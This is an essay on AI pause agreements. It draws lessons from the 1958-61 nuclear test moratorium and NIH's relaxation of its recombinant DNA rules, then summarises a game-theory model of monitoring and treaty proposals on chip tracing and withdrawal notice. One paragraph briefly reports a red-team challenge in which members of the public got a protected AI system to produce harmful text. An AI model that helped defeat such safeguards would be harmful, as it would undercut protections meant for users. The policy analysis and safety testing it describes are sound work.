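The test pause was never based on a treaty. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was stopping its tests. In August President Eisenhower offered to withhold American tests for a year from 31 October, when negotiations were to begin, as long as the Soviet Union did not resume. According to Time's *The Atom*, this condition covered only explosions that Western monitors could detect. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, record that all three nuclear powers carried out last-minute tests that September and October.

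The Soviet Union had agreed to the talks but not to stop testing by 31 October, and it went on testing for a few days after that date. The Americans detected the tests within days. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower wrote on 7 November that the Soviet tests released the United States from its offer, but he decided that the pause was worth keeping and said the country would hold off "for the time being".

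Eisenhower extended the American commitment only once, by two months, to 31 December 1959. Time reports that Britain did the same. The Soviet Union promised that August not to test unless "the Western Powers" resumed, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atom Tests*. Two days before the American commitment expired, with no treaty in sight, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) declared the United States "free to resume" testing. He promised only to announce any tests in advance, and said that weapons research would continue in the laboratory. For the last twenty months of the pause, the United States was therefore committed only to giving notice, and the Soviet promise depended on Western behaviour.

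France had not promised to stop testing, and it tested four bombs in the Sahara between February 1960 and April 1961. Since France belonged to NATO, the Soviet Union could argue that a Western power was testing while its allies negotiated. Czechoslovakia made this complaint in a statement to the United Nations and said that the United States and Britain had done nothing to stop the French. It was a reasonable complaint about the pause but a strained reading of the Soviet promise, because France could hardly "resume" tests it had never held.

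In July 1961 the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing, a group of scientists advising President Kennedy, reported that it did not know whether the Soviet Union had tested in secret. Some activity looked suspicious, but innocent explanations were equally good. The panel estimated that the Soviet Union might take the technological lead in three to four years if it tested extensively underground while the United States did nothing. It also judged that none of the tests American weapons designers wanted was so urgent that a reasonable delay would be critical. The Defense Department opposed waiting, and its research director, Harold Brown, wrote that underground testing should resume as soon as it was "politically expedient".

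Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, moved first. At a Kremlin meeting that July, he announced his decision to resume testing, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was the only person there who openly objected. The Soviet news agency broadcast the decision on 30 August. The State Department's *Editorial Note* says that American intelligence had learned of the announcement beforehand, early enough for officials to begin drafting a reply. The first bomb went off 49 hours after the broadcast, according to Time's *Russia*. The CIA (1961) thought the Berlin crisis had almost certainly played a major role in the timing.

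The Soviet Union carried out more than 40 tests in about two months. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place in Nevada ten days later. Atmospheric tests needed much more preparation, and the United States could not begin them until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. Kennedy explained the delay and the decision in *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), an address to the nation. He said that the Soviet Union had been preparing in secret for many months, and that its tests had brought real gains but not superiority. He added that a second Soviet series might be more dangerous if the West did not test. The breakout surprised the United States, but it still had time to respond because its existing stockpile was, as Kennedy had said in August, "wholly adequate".

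The Soviet Union announced its tests, so better seismic stations would not have helped. The Americans missed the preparations, which no agreement prohibited. According to Time, Kennedy asked early in 1962 for inspections that would detect preparations too. Preparations are much harder to verify than an explosion, since the United States had itself continued to design weapons throughout the pause. Kennedy also considered another moratorium with American laboratories on permanent standby, but concluded that it was impossible because good scientists would not spend years preparing an experiment that might never happen. His *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) ruled out "again accepting an indefinite moratorium".

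An AI company would find it easier to stay ready to resume training during a pause. Its chips can serve customers and its researchers can work on safety. It could also collect data, write training code and build data centres without breaking a ban on training, then start a very large run the day after withdrawing from the agreement. Parties worried about this would have to restrict these preparations too, or agree on a notice period long enough for everyone else to catch up.

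### Loosening the recombinant DNA guidelines

NIH's guidelines for recombinant DNA experiments also weakened, but largely as planned, and the reasons were public. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, admits that the 1976 version needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote it had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew how unlikely *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, was to become an epidemic germ. They had also included no procedure for changing the rules, so the rules barely changed for two and a half years.

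The evidence for loosening the NIH guidelines came partly from a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where scientists pooled what they knew about the K-12 strain of E. coli and the DNA it could carry. NIH also paid for experiments to test the hazard. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into K-12 and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Opponents had gone to court to stop the experiment, but in March 1978 a judge refused to block it.

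NIH held a two-day hearing on its draft in December 1977. Critics challenged some of the containment levels, so NIH called further meetings of experts on viruses and plant diseases. The health department held another hearing in September 1978, and officials reviewed 170 letters before the new rules took effect in January 1979. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes the procedure for later changes. NIH had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before the national advisory committee discussed it in open session, and NIH's director then decided. The committee also gained 14 new members, six of them from outside biology.

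| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| January 1979 | Many experiments exempt, and lower containment for others |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for some work with K-12, the host in about 80 per cent of studies; many scientists now notified only their own biosafety committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for work with more kinds of host cell |
| July 1981 | Most work with K-12 and a few other hosts exempt |
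| April 1982 | Rules simplified, but still compulsory for institutions with NIH money |

The committee's refusal to make the rules voluntary is good evidence that it was weighing the risks. In April 1981 two of its members, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties, but a working group rejected the idea. After months of redrafting, the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version by the group's chair, Susan Gottesman, which kept the rules compulsory and kept prior review for some experiments. NIH continued to require review of some riskier experiments even when they used E. coli K-12.

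A relaxation of this kind differs from erosion because someone has learned something about the danger and shown the evidence to people who could object. The US gain-of-function pause ended when the government had written a new policy, rather than when anyone had shown the experiments to be safe. A cautious observer would also check who asked for the change. Many of the committee's members were biologists, and the exemption of July 1981 followed a letter from representatives of the universities' biosafety committees, whose workload it reduced. They had an interest in the change, although the evidence supported it.

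A verifier should not copy NIH's 1980 decision to stop requiring details of many E. coli K-12 experiments just as it was lowering their containment. If NIH had misjudged the risk, it would have been slower to notice. It could have kept requiring these details for a few more years with little extra work for the scientists.

### How the response window shrinks

The American panel of 1961 thought the United States could ignore secret Soviet tests for three or four years before losing its lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to calculate the equivalent period for AI and shows that it can shrink even when both sides comply. Gan imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop making AI more capable, and then the follower secretly starts again.

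The follower gains on the leader through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods that the leader has already discovered. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. If both speeds are steady, the time to catch up is:

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Here G is the gap, a is the follower's speed from its own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. Suppose the follower is six steps behind and has been advancing one step a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Then δ is 0.8/6, or about 0.133, and catching up takes 12 months. A follower that advanced one step a month entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

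During the pause the gap stays the same but computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so the follower's own research could go twice as fast after a year. In the simple formula, doubling that speed from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the catch-up time to about 8 months, and doubling it again cuts it to about 5. Gan's fuller calculation, in which research also speeds up as AI improves, gives 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme, which is zero in the main example.

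Gan then asks whether two governments would sign and keep such an agreement. Each government's payoff, in arbitrary units, is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one breaks the pause, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

Inspections must make cheating worth no more than complying. If inspectors catch a secret programme in time, the other country restarts and the cheater is back in a race worth 1.0. With a chance q of timely detection, cheating is worth 1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q), which falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when q is about 32 per cent. Inspectors who would find such a programme at an average rate of m per month have a chance of 1 − e^(−mw) of finding it within a window of w months, so they need a higher rate to have the same chance in a shorter window.

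The cost of monitoring must also not exceed what a country gains by cooperating instead of racing. That gain is 1.5, and Gan sets the cost at 27 × m, where m is the monthly monitoring rate. Neither country will therefore accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 a month. At that rate, the chance of catching a cheater in time is below 32 per cent if the window is shorter than 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after that cost (a race pays 1.0) |
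| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than bear the cost of monitoring. If the leader needs two months to restart, this happens at month 10.9 instead. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start, because the countries would need a window of 13.79 months. Halving it keeps cooperation possible through month 31.8. The model stops applying at that point because the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up, so month 31.8 does not mark a breakdown in cooperation.

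Deterrence in this sense is a low standard. A cheater who faces a 32 per cent chance of detection still has a 68 per cent chance of success, and the agreement holds only because both governments make the same rational calculation. Limiting a cheater's chance of success to 10 per cent would require a detection rate of 0.19 a month (ln 10 ÷ 12), even with a 12-month window. That would cost about 5.2 units, more than three times what either country gains from the agreement.

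### What the model assumes

Gan proves that the window keeps shrinking towards zero if both countries stand still while the follower's research capacity grows. With fixed payoffs and monitoring costs, any such agreement therefore has a last workable date. That date depends on assumed numbers. Gan says that no evidence guides the payoffs. The monitoring cost is also illustrative, and the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time follow a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group.

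Several of these choices make a large difference. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader and relied on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months, so the two could not cooperate at all at the baseline cost. Gan also fixes the window for answering a breakout by the leader at 12 months. If that window shrinks too, and 12 months' worth of full-speed progress is enough for the leader to win, month 18.9 becomes month 12.4.

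Another assumption in the model is that once the follower passes the leader, the leader has lost its position and it is "too late". But in the same simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months and then restarted would still be first to build AI better than the best human experts in every field. So a breakout is decisive only if the follower can use a temporary lead to do lasting harm, for example through a cyberattack.

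The threat to restart must also be believable. The underlying scenario gives full-speed development a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, much higher than the risk in the payoffs above. With the scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather let the follower go ahead than join the race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research during the pause makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement then works only until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain less from cooperating, and at the baseline cost the agreement fails almost immediately.

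The cause of the shrinking window is probably the more useful lesson for negotiators. Gan takes growth in computing power as given, but an agreement could limit it. If neither country added chips during the pause, computing growth would no longer shorten the window, though secret improvements in training methods still would. Gan suggests other ways to gain time. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5.

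### Plan A's five-year pause

Gan wrote the model partly to test a proposal that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that six people wrote the proposal, including Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who disclosed Microsoft's early test of GPT-4. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments intervene, which delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040.

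In Gan's summary, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. They declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips, train models only in audited data centres and open their research to each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped write the scenario, says the scheme traces 98.5 per cent of chips. If the world had 16 million chips, the untraced 1.5 per cent would be 240,000, more than enough for a serious secret project.

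If computing power kept doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow about a thousandfold (2¹⁰) during the five-year pause, which is hard to believe when nobody is allowed to train a better model. If it doubled only once a year, the follower's own research would be 5.7 times as fast by the end of the pause. The simple formula then gives a catch-up time of about four months, still well below the 6.89 months that the example requires.

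That comparison is somewhat unfair to Plan A. In the model, a cheating country can put its whole research programme back to work, whereas under Plan A most of its chips would be in data centres with inspectors on site. A secret project would have only the hidden chips, so catching up would take longer. But Plan A's pause would come at a much higher level of capability than the one in Gan's example, so a breakout might matter sooner. The plan's success would depend on finding most of the hidden chips and making inspection cheap enough to continue for five years.

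The pause described in an interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) may continue indefinitely past its restart date if researchers have not learned how to make advanced AI pursue the aims people intend. That avoids restarting on schedule with the problem unsolved, but both governments would have to decide whether anyone has solved it.

### Agreeing when to stop

Arms control and environmental treaties offer little guidance on when to end a pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed eight agreements, including the main nuclear treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement. None specifies what would show that the world no longer needs it. Their exit provisions mostly cover how a country can leave while the problem remains. Several let a member withdraw after "extraordinary events", and the member largely judges for itself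 what counts. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other members still dispute whether it was valid.

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, considers how countries might gradually raise a cap on training compute. A good condition for raising it would track the real danger, and all sides could tell when it had been met, but these two aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but reaching it is no evidence of safety, and developers can prepare for the day. A record without AI accidents is also fairly easy to check. However, safe use of today's models is weak evidence about much stronger ones, and someone who wanted to prolong the cap could cause an accident on purpose.

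Progress in safety research is the most relevant criterion for ending a pause, and countries could ask a council of experts to judge it. They might still reject the council's judgment, because one government may worry most about AI escaping human control and another about unemployment. Technical tests don't remove the disagreement. Finke describes a trial in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful text. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A council might have raised the cap after the first trial but would probably have refused after the public challenge.

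NIH had an easier job because it could test the feared bacteria on mice, whereas researchers under an AI pause can't test a system they aren't allowed to build. They have to extrapolate from weaker models, and experts disagree about how far that is reasonable. Raising the cap in small steps and testing after each one would reduce the problem. This would resemble the way NIH relaxed its rules over several years, but it would not help much if dangerous abilities appeared suddenly between two steps.

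Finke proposes a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to write the conditions for raising the cap. A member could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to match the leaders and started building a data centre, a member that gave notice at that point would be free to train again by the time the data centre was finished.

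A short notice period protects the country that leaves, but the countries that stay might want a longer one. Four months is much better than the 49 hours' notice the Soviet Union gave in 1961, but a country could still prepare in secret before giving notice, as the Soviet Union did, and leave its competitors only four months to restart. Building times may also fall as construction companies gain experience, so a notice period that is right when the agreement begins could be too long by its third year.

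Finke leaves the hardest decision until the end of the five years, when the members must approve the organisation's conditions. If they can't, they may agree to a two-year extension or let the cap expire. Any country that wants to resume is therefore in a strong position, since it can reject both the conditions and the extension and wait for the cap to expire. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has the opposite default. It keeps its limits until AI can advance without catastrophic risk, so a country that wants to continue the pause can remain unconvinced that this point has been reached. A government that expects to be ahead when the pause ends will probably insist on Finke's arrangement, and its rival will have good reason to refuse.
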